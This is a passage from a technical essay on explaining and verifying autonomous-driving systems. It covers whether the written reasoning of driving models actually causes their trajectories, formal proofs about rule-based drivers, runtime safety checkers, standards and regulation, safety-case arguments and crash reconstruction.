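Rountree and colleagues enforce the first goal in a way that would be hard to justify on a road. They replace an absent concept with an artificial version marked as present, and penalise the network if its output changes. If the concept is "approaching stopped vehicle", an engineer would want the output to change.

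In the racing game, CCW-Net also copied the expert's controls less closely than CW-Net, with an average squared error of 0.0419 against 0.0015, although both completed the track. Leakage would explain part of this gap, because three scores can reproduce precise steering, throttle and brake commands more easily if they carry more information than whether there is a left turn, a right turn or a straight. In the aircraft task, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.125 and 0.122, so greater faithfulness doesn't always make the copy worse.

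Naming concepts accurately is poor evidence of faithfulness, even within CCW-Net. When Rountree and colleagues made 10% of the training labels wrong, the share of the effect that came from present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6% in one set of aircraft tests, while concept accuracy hardly changed.

### Editing what a driving model writes

Driving models that write their reasoning before they steer, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, have no layer that forces the decision to follow from the stated reasons. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, warns that some designs produce both the text and the trajectory from the same visual features, without making the trajectory depend on the text. The text may then be a rationalisation of an action the model would have taken anyway.

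Written reasoning is easy to edit, so researchers can apply the intervention test directly. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes several versions. One changes the meaning of the text, and another deletes text, such as a sentence about speeding up at a toll gate. A third edits the image to remove an object named in the text, then lets the model produce new reasoning and a new trajectory.

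A natural measure of the result is the average distance between the two trajectories:

change = (1 / n) × Σ distance(p_t, q_t)

Here p_t is the car's planned position at step t with the original text, q_t is its position with the edited text, and n is the number of steps. If the text matters, replacing "stay behind the slow vehicle" with "move into the middle lane" should produce a large change, while replacing "slow vehicle" with "slow car" should produce almost none. The survey explicitly requires that irrelevant edits leave the action stable. If the trajectory shifted after every edit, it would depend more on the wording than on the reasons.

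*CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes the written reasoning of two driving models, AlpaMayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, as "functionally decorative". The experimenters gave each model contradictory reasoning for the same scene, such as texts calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The trajectories were nearly identical as long as the model had either the camera images or the car's recent motion. Deleting the reasoning while keeping both inputs also left the trajectory almost unchanged.

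The forged texts were unusual, so the model might ignore them yet still use its own reasoning in normal driving. It has probably never seen an empty road paired with an order to brake hard in training, and ignoring the order may be sensible. The deletion test weakens this explanation, since removing the text introduces no contradiction and still made little difference.

Redundancy is another possible explanation. The images and the text may each be enough to make the model wait, just as a red light and a pedestrian are each enough to make the car brake. The OpenREAD results weakly support this explanation, because the text had a slight influence once the experimenters removed the images. The AlpaMayo-1.5 results don't support it, because the text had no measurable influence in any combination they tested.

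These results are strong evidence that the sentences don't control the trajectory in these two models, but they don't show that the reasons in the sentences are wrong. If a model writes "the car on the right is moving over, so stay behind" and stays behind because it detected that car in the image, the explanation names the real cause even though the sentence had no effect. Editing the text can't test this, but removing the car from the image can. If the trajectory stays the same without the car, the explanation was unfaithful.

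Experiments that edit the image matter more to an investigator than those that edit the text, although they are harder to do well. Both are needed to learn whether the text can be trusted in untested cases. If the text controls the trajectory, a reader has some assurance about the next drive, but if the two only tend to agree, they could diverge in an unfamiliar scene without any visible sign.

Generating reasoning gives a model extra computation before it outputs a trajectory, so the difference that reasoning made to AdaThinkDrive's trajectories doesn't show that the content of the reasoning mattered. An experimenter could test whether the content matters by replacing the reasoning with unrelated text of the same length.

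### Training a trajectory to follow the text

Alpamayo-R1 was trained with a reward for agreement between its reasoning and its actions, but such a reward needn't make the text a cause of the action. A model can earn it by deriving both from the same images and making them match. In the lane-change scene, such a model would write "stay behind" and plan to stay behind, and it would still stay behind if someone deleted the sentence.

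To make the text affect the trajectory, a developer could train on edited examples. For a scene where both following and overtaking are safe, the model would see the same images twice, once with a text and trajectory for following and once with a text and trajectory for overtaking. It could then predict the right trajectory only by using the text. A stricter design would hide the images from the part that plans the trajectory, as CW-Net hides them from its final layer. But a sentence such as "there is a gap in the middle lane" leaves out the exact speeds and distances that the planner needs, and if training made the model encode them in its choice of words, leakage would return.

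Errors in the text become more dangerous as the trajectory depends more on it. If the model writes "the middle lane is clear" when the images show a car there, a trajectory that depends on the text will lead to a collision. A trajectory that draws directly on the images might avoid the collision, but the investigator would still have a false explanation.

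## Proving properties of a rule-based driver

A faithful reasoning path explains one past decision. Explicit rules also let an engineer check decisions the driver has never faced, because the rules depend on a limited set of conditions and a program can check every combination. Each combination is a symbolic state. Rules A and C test two conditions, which gives four states.

| Slow vehicle ahead | Middle lane clear | Rules that match |
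|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A and C |
| Yes | No | C |
| No | Yes | None |
| No | No | None |

Twenty yes-or-no conditions would give about a million states, too many for a person to read but few enough for a computer to check. For larger rule sets, engineers use a solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. They write a formula that describes a violation. If the solver establishes that no values satisfy it, this proves that the violation can't occur in any state, including states that a million test drives could miss.

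### Gaps and clashes between rules

Coverage means that at least one rule matches in every state. Rules A and C fail this check because neither matches on an open road. The engineer can fill the gap with a rule D: IF there is no slow vehicle ahead, THEN stay in lane at the desired speed. Deng and colleagues' literal driver failed in its reasoning in about one in eight highway cases. If empty conflict sets caused those failures, a coverage check would have listed the states responsible before any simulation was run.

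An ACT-R driver needs a broader check, because one rule often has to fill a buffer before another can match. In *But does it really do that?*, Langenfeld, Westphal and colleagues (2018) define a deadlock as a state where no rule can fire although the task isn't finished. They make a copy of the buffers for each step, write formulas that link each copy to the next through the rules, and use a solver to check whether the program can reach a deadlock.

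The test case for this method was a model of how people solve puzzles such as "a is left of b, c is right of b". One mistyped variable in one rule would leave the model stuck on a particular pair of statements. The solver proved in a fraction of a second that the correct version does not deadlock in its first six steps. In a driver model, six rule firings cover only about 0.3 seconds, so a proof for a whole drive would have to cover far more than six steps.

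In *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models*, Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski (2019) removed the limit on steps. They turned each rule and each memory into a small state machine with a clock, and used a model checker (a program that explores every state a system can reach) to follow every possible choice among the matching rules. Checking an addition model with 1,000 rules took 11.9 seconds on a laptop. Checking the puzzle model, which has about 40 rules, took 0.146 seconds and found no deadlock for any combination of statements.

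These times are encouraging, but the models solve sums and puzzles with a handful of values, and the analysis assumes perfect memory. A driver model also has to represent distances, speeds and forgetting. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) names complexity as the main drawback of cognitive models for formal verification.

Soar programs can go through similar checks. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) describes a translator that converts the rules of a Soar agent for urban air mobility into the input language of a model checker. The IF part of each rule becomes a condition on a change of state, and the THEN part supplies the new values.

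A conflict check looks for two rules that can match in the same situation but require incompatible actions. Rules A and C conflict whenever a slow vehicle is ahead and the middle lane is clear. The engineer could add "the middle lane is not clear" to rule C, but the car would then overtake at every opportunity, leaving no choice to be learned through reinforcement learning.

Gall and Frühwirth (2017), in *A Decidable Confluence Test for Cognitive Models in ACT-R*, give a test for whether the choice between competing rules affects the outcome. The test constructs a state in which both rules match, applies each one separately, and checks whether the two results can reach a common state. If one rule checks the mirror before the speedometer and another does the reverse, the driver ends up with the same information, so the clash is harmless. The clash between rules A and C matters because they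 leave the car in different lanes. The test works only for programs that finish, so an engineer would have to apply it to one driving decision at a time.

*An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* concedes that requiring the same result every time is usually too strict, because people have competing strategies, but adds that some sequences of rules should still run without interference. Emergency braking is an obvious candidate. A conflict check can list every rule that could compete with "brake for the pedestrian", and the engineer can then narrow the conditions of those rules.

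### Never pulling into an occupied lane

A safety property describes something that must never happen. For the lane-change scene, one such property in LTL is

G(middle lane occupied → ¬ change lane)

A violation would need a state where the middle lane is occupied and a matching rule outputs a lane change. Only rule A outputs lane changes, and it requires a clear middle lane. The lane would have to be clear and occupied at once, so there is no such state.

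This proof doesn't use the utilities, and reinforcement learning never changes a rule's conditions, so the proof holds before and after training and for every random draw. With a neural driver, every update changes the function that chooses the action, so an engineer would have to repeat the proof for the new weights.

The same check would catch the NL2CA translation error in which the first formula left out the middle lane. The solver would reject the resulting rule and return a counterexample with a slow vehicle ahead and a car in the middle lane.

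But the property covers only the moment when the driver gives the order. A lane change took people about five seconds in Salvucci's comparison, and the lane can fill in that time. A more useful property is

G(changing lane → middle lane clear)

This property is false. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, both cars are 1.8 metres wide and level with each other, and both start moving sideways at 0.7 m/s. Rule A fires while the middle lane is clear. The second car crosses the lane marking 1.2 seconds later, and the two cars touch after 3.7 seconds.

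The engineer can add a rule E: IF the car is changing lane and the middle lane is occupied, THEN return. The driver then has 2.5 seconds to reverse its sideways movement, or 1.9 seconds if the other car moves sideways twice as fast. The slow vehicle may also be blocking the way back by then. To prove that the cars never collide, the engineer therefore needs equations for how they move and limits on what the other drivers can do, neither of which is in the rules.

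Errors in the buffers leave another gap. Rule A will fire if the perception software misses a car in the middle lane, or if the driver recalls a glance from two seconds ago and the lane has filled since. To carry the proof over to the road, the engineer has to assume

G(middle lane really occupied → buffer says "occupied")

and no analysis of the rules can establish that.

Some verification tools make this limit explicit by stating properties in terms of the agent's beliefs. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends agents programmed with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, whose code a model checker can examine before use. Its example property is that the agent will eventually *believe* it has reached its goal. In those terms, rule A guarantees that the car won't start a lane change while it believes the lane is occupied.

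An engineer can also monitor the proof's assumptions while the system runs, as *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) describes for a simulated Mars rover. For the car, a monitor could raise an alarm when a neighbour moves sideways faster than the proof allowed for, although the car may then have little time to respond.

### When the proof becomes a probability

Suppose the engineer wants the driver never to pull out when a car is in the right lane. They add a rule to follow in that situation but leave rule A unchanged. Both rules match when the middle lane is clear, so a yes-or-no check fails even if the program would rarely choose rule A.

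The engineer can still limit the probability. If the chance of choosing rule A is at most p each time, the chance of choosing it at least once in n decisions is at most

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If σ is √2, the new rule's utility is at least 9 and rule A's is at most 1, then p, the probability of choosing rule A in a single decision, is at most 0.0035. The probability of choosing it at least once in ten decisions is then at most 3.4%. With the utilities of 10 and 8.2 calculated earlier for such a pair of rules, p is about 0.22, and the probability of choosing the lower-utility rule at least once in five decisions is 71%.

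Unlike the proof about the occupied lane, this limit depends on the utilities, so the engineer must recalculate it whenever they change. More training can't reduce it to zero. Adding "the right lane is empty" to rule A restores a yes-or-no proof, so the rules' conditions should exclude anything that must never happen.

### What researchers have proved about ACT-R drivers

A wrong choice doesn't always cause a crash, so an engineer who wants to calculate the probability of a crash also has to model the traffic. Eiras and colleagues did this in 2019 by converting Salvucci's highway driver and the road into a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. Each state records the car's position, speed, acceleration and lane, the time, and whether the next step is steering or deciding.

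They simulated each lane change in advance and stored only its start, its end and any collision on the way, because with a fine grid of road positions the number of states would have grown too quickly. This accounts for what happens during the manoeuvre, as long as the other vehicle moves predictably.

The scenario was a 500-metre stretch of two-lane highway with one other vehicle, which travelled at a constant 15 m/s. The modelled driver started 50 metres behind it at 25 m/s. The property was "the car eventually crashes", and the model checker calculated its probability as 0.489.

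They then added an assistance system that could suggest slowing down, changing lane or staying in it, and could make small corrections to speed and steering. A second calculation found the best strategy for using these interventions, which reduced the crash probability to 0.242. The title uses the term "correct-by-construction" for such systems, but the method guarantees only that no other strategy with the same interventions does better in this model.

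A crash in nearly half of all encounters with a slower vehicle isn't a believable figure for real drivers. Eiras and colleagues attribute it partly to memory decay and distraction, yet their Markov chain replaces Salvucci's decision rules with a formula:

probability of moving left = exp(−α × time headway)

Here α is a setting, and random noise in the judged distance represents human error. The formula does not account for the driver forgetting a car. Even if the calculation is exact, it applies only to this simplified driver. Eiras and colleagues leave the comparison with real data to later work.

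Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, simplified an ACT-R driver in a different way. Their driver follows another car on a single-lane road. A learning program fed the driver sequences of time headways, divided into four levels, and recorded which rules fired and what acceleration it chose. From these records, the program built a state machine with 13 states and 52 transitions that reproduces the driver's responses.

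The model checker UPPAAL then treated driving as a game between a controller, which can override the driver, and everything else, including the driver, the leading car and sensor errors. UPPAAL found a strategy for the controller that keeps the follower behind the leader until the destination under every behaviour in the model.

The guarantee is stronger than that of Eiras and colleagues, but it covers a much smaller problem. The property compares two positions. If these are the centres of the cars, a gap of two metres would count as safe even though the cars would overlap. Hajnorouzi and colleagues compared the learned state machine with the full ACT-R driver only on random input sequences, so the state machine could be missing a rare response. Their framework includes a step for feeding failures back into the learning, but they hadn't yet applied it.

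When there is no hazard, the controller should pass on the driver's acceleration unchanged. In the published sample of a simulated drive, however, the car applies a different value in two of the three rows marked as having no hazard. This may be because the columns show values from different moments.

Both driving studies prove properties of a simplified copy of the driver, whereas Langenfeld and colleagues checked the rules themselves, but for much easier tasks. Readable rules make simple checks easier without making traffic less complex. Combining the two approaches is hard because, as Hajnorouzi and colleagues explain, current methods for constructing controllers don't appear able to handle a translation of a complete ACT-R model.

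### Proofs about decision trees

A decision tree suits this kind of proof because each path to a leaf is a list of simple tests, and each leaf has a fixed action. If the surroundings also follow simple equations, a solver can combine those equations with the tree's tests and actions.

Bastani and colleagues did this for a tree that VIPER had copied from a network playing a simplified version of Pong. They wanted to prove that the paddle never misses. They only had to show that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there, because the same argument then applies after each return. With a screen height of 20 and a minimum vertical speed of 1, the ball needs at most 40 steps to return, so the solver had to consider only 40 steps to cover a game of any length.

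The solver found the miss described earlier, near the edge of the screen. With a slightly longer paddle, the proof succeeded. Another proof covers a tree that balances a pole on a moving cart. It identifies a region of starting positions from which the pole always returns upright, using an approximation of the cart's physics.

The simplified version of Pong replaced the opponent with a wall. The researchers had no equations for the ordinary Atari version, so they couldn't prove that the tree never loses. Instead, they checked its robustness, meaning whether small changes in the input can change the action.

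Driving is more like the Atari game, because nobody has equations for how the opponent, here the car on the right, behaves. An engineer could prove that a 10-centimetre error in that car's measured position won't change the tree's action in a given situation, but proving that the tree never crashes would require assumptions about how the car behaves. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) trains trees directly in four driving scenarios and argues that they allow verification linked to safety guarantees, though such guarantees would require the same assumptions.

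*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER because its trees can grow so deep that a person can't work through the calculation. A solver can still check such trees easily, so a proof doesn't require anyone to understand the policy.

The proof applies to the car's behavior only if the tree controls the car. If the network still controls it, the network could fail in any state where its action differs from the tree's, even if the tree is provably safe there.

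### A separate checker around an unreadable policy

A developer can also leave the policy unreadable and put a separate checking program between it and the car. The checker replaces any proposed action that could lead to danger.

Suppose the car is following another at 15 m/s, both can brake equally hard, and the checker takes half a second to apply the brakes. If the car holds its speed during that half second, it travels 7.5 metres further than the car in front before both stop. The checker can allow an action only if braking afterwards would still prevent a collision. If the car starts with enough room, it always has a safe response left, whatever the policy proposes.

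A readable policy does not help prove this property. The same is true for any danger the checker can measure correctly, as long as the checker always has a safe fallback and other road users stay within the assumed limits. A developer could then use whichever policy drives best.

In outline, the controller of Hajnorouzi and colleagues predicts the next one or two steps and normally accepts the driver's acceleration. At low risk, it prompts the driver to look again, and at high risk, it brakes. In one simulated moment, the driver chose to accelerate with the lead vehicle 15 metres ahead, and the controller braked instead.

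Its limits must be chosen carefully, however. One of their examples is a minimum headway of 1.5 seconds, but Salvucci's driver aims for 1 second, so the controller would intervene during ordinary following. A checker that blocks too much can leave a car stuck or make it brake in front of other traffic for no obvious reason.

The lane-change scene is harder because braking may no longer help once the car is halfway into the middle lane. The checker has to reject the manoeuvre before it starts, so it must also check the car in the right lane. If it checks only the middle lane, it will allow the same mistake that rule A makes. The checker must therefore be readable enough for someone to notice the missing condition, even if nobody reads the policy.

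A checker that uses the same perception software as the policy will miss the same vehicles. Separate sensors reduce this risk, but readable driving rules don't, because they would receive the same false symbol from the perception software.

Readability still matters for faults that the checker hides. For example, a separate safety system stopped Motional's test car for a cyclist, which made a faulty planner appear to work.

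Some requirements are also difficult to specify for a checker. A checker can enforce a minimum distance, but it would need a much richer description of the road to determine whether a car should let someone merge or follow a police officer's gestures. The engineer has to examine how the policy makes a decision when no checker can test it.

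## What reasoning paths can add to a safety case

Separate checkers and proofs about rules each cover part of what can go wrong on the road, but someone has to judge the whole vehicle before it goes into traffic. That judgment is usually based on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its operating domain. The operating domain is the roads, weather, speeds and traffic the manufacturer intends the vehicle for.

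A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on dry three-lane highways", and divides it into narrower claims until there is evidence for each. One of these might be that the car doesn't pull out into another vehicle's path. The evidence could include error rates for the perception software, the proof that rule A never fires while the buffer holds "occupied", thousands of simulated lane changes, and a list of near misses from test drives. A reviewer can challenge any item, or the step from the items to the claim. Here, the reviewer should ask whether any simulated lane change included a second car moving over from the right.

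### What standards and laws require

ISO 26262 (2018 edition) covers hazards caused by faults, such as a brake controller that fails. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that can't pick out a grey car in fog. Rule A's missing condition about the right lane belongs under ISO 21448, because the program runs as its designers wrote it. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers components that use AI. UL 4600 (first published in 2020) is a standard for the safety case itself. It lists what the argument must address without prescribing a technology or a pass mark. Reasoning paths could serve as evidence under any of these standards, but none requires a reason for each action.

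The EU's regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles combines tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and requires the vehicle to record data. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. It also lets regulators demand information from the company responsible for a vehicle, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. An inspector could ask for a decision log, but the Act doesn't require anyone to build a driver that produces a readable one.

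On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent person. They must also run an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles after deployment. The drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to a March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

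The safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir calls the UN's approach technology-neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Rule-based and neural drivers therefore face the same requirements, and the published summaries mention no requirement to explain individual decisions. A UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, whereas WAM gave a date about a month after adoption. The dates may differ because the rules fall under two international agreements.

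The UN rules require vehicles to store safety-relevant data. A proposal of 15 May, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have set the recording interval for images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Such images could show the car on the right starting to move over, but not whether any of the driver's rules had a condition about that car. An investigator would also need the driver's rules and decision log to find that out.

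### An argument with four premises

To argue from readable reasoning paths to the safety of the vehicle, a manufacturer needs four premises:

1. The path caused the action.
2. A reviewer can tell a sound reason from an unsound one.
3. The reviewed paths represent the operating domain.
4. Sound reasons lead this vehicle to safe outcomes.

A rule-based driver can meet the requirement that the path caused the action if its log is complete, including the utilities and the random draws. Models that write out their reasoning are less able to meet it. In *CausalDriveBench*, the trajectories hardly changed when the experimenters edited the text, so a reviewer would have been checking text that had little effect on the driving.

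### Recognising a bad reason

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested how people react to wrong explanations. They showed 232 people simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds, with explanations on the dashboard and in a synthetic voice. Each person saw nine scenes in three versions that differed only in the explanation.

In one scene, the car brakes for a pedestrian. The correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the right action but the wrong reason, a cyclist, and a third had the car merging right because of a cyclist. The ratings below are averages out of 10, except in the last row, which gives the share of people who would rely on the car instead of taking control.

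| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

People clearly responded to the errors, which is encouraging. But the errors were easy to notice, because the video contradicted the explanation and each person also saw the correct version of the same scene. A reasoning path can be harder to judge, because its reasons can be true but leave out something important, such as the car in the right lane.

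Confidence in the driving fell by about 1.5 points when only the reason was wrong. A reviewer could therefore mark down a good driver because of a poor explanation. The reverse error, where a good explanation makes bad driving look better, would be more dangerous. Kaufman and colleagues didn't test it because their car always drove well, but they cite earlier research in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway.

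They also found that a wrong reason reduced comfort less in scenes that people rated as more harmful. This may only mean that comfort was already low in those scenes, but it should still worry a safety reviewer, because those are the scenes where reviewers most need to notice a bad reason.

How specific an explanation is also affects what people can detect. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, put 39 people in a virtual-reality car for three drives of about four minutes. On one drive, the explanations were vague, so a cyclist was a "vehicle" and a red light was a "traffic sign". On the other two, they were specific, but 1 of 22 was wrong on one drive and 12 of 24 on the other. The car avoided collisions and obeyed the traffic rules throughout. People gave these average ratings on a 7-point scale:

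| | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Anxiety was significantly higher when half the explanations were wrong than on either of the other drives. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations made passengers feel less safe, but perceived safety on the vague drive didn't differ significantly from that on either specific drive. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) appears to describe the same 39 people, so its results aren't independent confirmation.

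A vague explanation thus reassured passengers about as well as a specific one that was nearly always right, but the vague one hid any mistakes. The car could say "Stopping because of the traffic sign on my lane" whether it had identified a red light or misread a green one. That may satisfy passengers, but a reviewer needs to know what the car detected and which values the rule tested.

Preference is an even weaker test, because the better of two explanations can still give the wrong cause. In *UniDrive* (2026), 25 licensed drivers compared explanations from two models and judged UniDrive's more accurate in 76.8% of cases.

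All these people were judging explanations as drivers or passengers. A safety engineer would have training, more time and the rules themselves, and might do much better. Researchers could test this by planting faults, deleting a condition from some copies of a driver's rules. They would then mix the resulting paths with sound ones and ask engineers to mark the unsound paths. The share of planted faults the engineers miss and the number of sound paths they reject would both be useful evidence in a safety case.

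### Three million clean paths

Suppose reviewers recognise every bad reason and find none in n paths. Bad paths could still exist outside the sample. If a share p of all paths is bad, and the reviewers pick paths independently and at random from the whole operating domain, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

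n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Paths reviewed, none bad | 95% upper bound on the share of bad paths |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

At one minute per path, checking three million paths would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. The result would still be modest, because if the driver makes one choice a second, a rate of one bad reason per million choices would allow one about every 280 hours of driving.

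The bound also assumes perfect reviewers. If they catch only 80% of bad paths, they must review 3.75 million paths without finding a bad one to get the same result. If they never recognise a particular kind of fault, such as a missing condition, no sample is large enough. If they find a single bad path among the three million, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Repairing the rule then changes the driver, so the old sample no longer describes it exactly.

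Independent samples are also hard to get. An ACT-R driver runs 20 cycles a second, so it would complete three million cycles in under 42 hours. But ten seconds behind the same slow vehicle produces 200 nearly identical cycles, which are closer to one sample than to 200. Those 42 hours might also all be on dry roads. If the manufacturer divides its operating domain into 50 combinations of road, weather and traffic and wants a bound of one in a million for each, it needs 150 million independent paths.

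Software could review some of the paths, for instance by flagging every lane change whose path contains no check of the right lane. But an engineer who can write that test can apply it directly to the rules and find the fault in rule A without collecting any paths. Reading the rules is therefore a better way to check the decision logic than sampling paths. Engineers still need to sample paths to learn how often each situation occurs and how often the symbols in the buffers are wrong.

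### When sound reasons lead to a crash

Even if every reason is sound, the car can crash. The total risk in a lane change has two parts:

P(crash) = P(bad reason) × P(crash given a bad reason) + P(sound reason) × P(crash given a sound reason)

A manufacturer that reviews reasoning paths learns only what share of the reasons are bad. Suppose one lane change in a million is made for a bad reason, and every such lane change ends in a crash. The rest are made for sound reasons, but one in 10,000 of them ends in a crash because the perception software missed a vehicle. That makes about 101 crashes per million lane changes, and eliminating every bad reason would prevent only one of them.

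These are illustrative numbers, but in the highway tests by Deng and colleagues, too, complete reasoning often ended in a failed drive.

Whether a reason is sound also depends on the vehicle. Pulling out in front of a car 41 metres behind may be sensible in a car that accelerates quickly, but not in a loaded truck driving by the same rules. To show that sound reasons lead this vehicle to safe outcomes, the manufacturer needs evidence of performance as well as readable reasons, including braking tests, perception tests, and simulations in which other vehicles react.

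### The case for judging by results

If the manufacturer needs performance evidence anyway, perhaps regulators should ignore the reasons for a car's decisions. People on the road care whether a car hits them, regardless of which rule it applied. Crash and test records include the effects of perception errors, worn brakes and other drivers' reactions, which a reasoning path leaves out. They also allow a fair comparison between rule-based and neural drivers. Drug regulators have set a precedent by approving drugs based on trial results before anyone understood how the drugs worked.

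Such records are also becoming large enough to use for comparing death rates. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that. The Korea Herald cites an International Energy Agency estimate that robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year, together they would cover 400 million miles a year.

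This argument is right for a large fleet with stable software and ordinary traffic, where a long record of few crashes would be better evidence of overall safety than any number of readable paths. But those 8,000 vehicles belong to different companies and run different software. A company with 500 of them would need 12 years to reach 300 million miles, and a company that hasn't launched has no such record.

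Overall rates are also a poor guide to rare events. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, describes a crash in which a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the robotaxi then moved about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph, with the pedestrian underneath. A fleet could drive for a very long time without encountering this sequence of events, so a good crash record would have given little warning.

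Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software. After an update like this, it's unclear how much the miles driven on the old version still count as evidence of safety. Most of the driving may be unchanged, but engineers have to find out which decisions the update affects. If the driver uses explicit rules, they can list every combination of conditions in which different rules now match or the rules' probabilities have changed, then test those cases. They can compare the old and new versions of a neural driver on recorded scenes, but they can't tell by inspecting the networks where else the two differ.

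A record can also look good because the car did the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose training has given rule C a utility of 6.7 and left rule A at 0, so the driver follows the slow vehicle with a probability of 0.991. If engineers test the lane-change scene 50 times, with one choice in each run, there is a 64% chance that the driver waits every time. They could then conclude that it responds correctly to the car on the right, although neither rule mentions that car. Motional's safe stops for a cyclist were misleading in a similar way, because a separate system had overridden the planner.

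With readable rules, a reviewer would see the gap in the lane-change driver at once, but not how often it causes a crash. That depends on the traffic, the perception software and the car's ability to recover, so the manufacturer also needs test results.

### Finding faults and analysing hazards

Engineers looking for faults need much less from reasoning paths than a manufacturer arguing for safety. One bad path proves that a fault exists, even if it doesn't come from a representative sample, so engineers can start with near misses, sudden braking and cases where a safety system overrode the driver. If rule A fired while a car was moving over from the right, they have found a fault to repair, however rare it is.

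Hazard analysis is meant to identify such dangers before they appear in a test. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily people could avoid the harm. Engineers can start with the conditions in the rules and ask what happens if each one is wrong. The table assumes that the driver also has rule D, which keeps the car at its desired speed when there is no slow vehicle ahead.

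| Condition | The car wrongly accepts it | The car wrongly rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow vehicle ahead | It slows down or changes lane for no reason | Rule D keeps up the speed, and the car may hit the vehicle ahead |
| Middle lane clear | Rule A may steer it into an occupied lane | It stays behind the slow vehicle |

Logs from test drives can then show how often each combination of conditions occurs. But the table has no row for the car on the right, because its rows come from the driver's rules, which don't include that car. A hazard analysis that starts from these rules will miss whatever they leave out.

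Engineers therefore need a list of dangers from another source. Kaufman and colleagues modelled their scenes on a US government list of common situations that lead to crashes. In one scene, a car in a parallel lane merges into the automated car's path. Engineers who compared the rules with such a list would find that no rule applies to this situation until the other car has entered the middle lane.

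### Reconstructing a crash

After a crash, investigators need to explain a single event, so they don't need a representative sample either. They can start from the log if the driver is rule-based. If such a driver had made the same mistake as the Cruise vehicle, its reasoning path might have included "side impact" as the condition for moving. Investigators could then have compared that condition with the camera images.

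*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to explain a crash without access to the car's reasoning. The method reruns the crash in a simulator with different obstacles removed to find a sufficient explanation, which is a set of obstacles that produces the same crash on its own and from which none can be left out.

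The method counts two crashes as the same only if the car hits the same obstacle. Otherwise, investigators might explain a different crash that happened after they removed obstacles from the road. An explanation can include only obstacles the car's sensor had observed, because an obstacle further along the track can't have influenced the driving.

Elimelech and colleagues tested the method on 32 simulated crashes of a car with a neural driver. In scenes with 15 obstacles, the median explanation contained three. Finding it by testing every combination took a median of 1,152 simulation runs. A faster version works as follows:

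1. It removes random groups of obstacles in 200 trial runs and records which removals change the outcome.
2. It gives each obstacle a responsibility score. If removing an obstacle on its own changes the outcome, the score is 1. If the smallest group that works contains three obstacles, each of them scores 1/3.
3. Starting from an empty track, it adds obstacles in order of their scores until the original crash happens again.
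4. It tests smaller combinations of those obstacles and keeps the smallest one that still produces the crash.

This took 399 runs, about a third as many as the full search, and found equally small explanations. Stopping before the last step took only 207 runs, but the median explanation grew to 7.5 obstacles. The Brighter Side of News' *Why do self-driving cars crash?* mentions savings of "orders of magnitude", which overstates the savings for the version that finds the smallest explanation.

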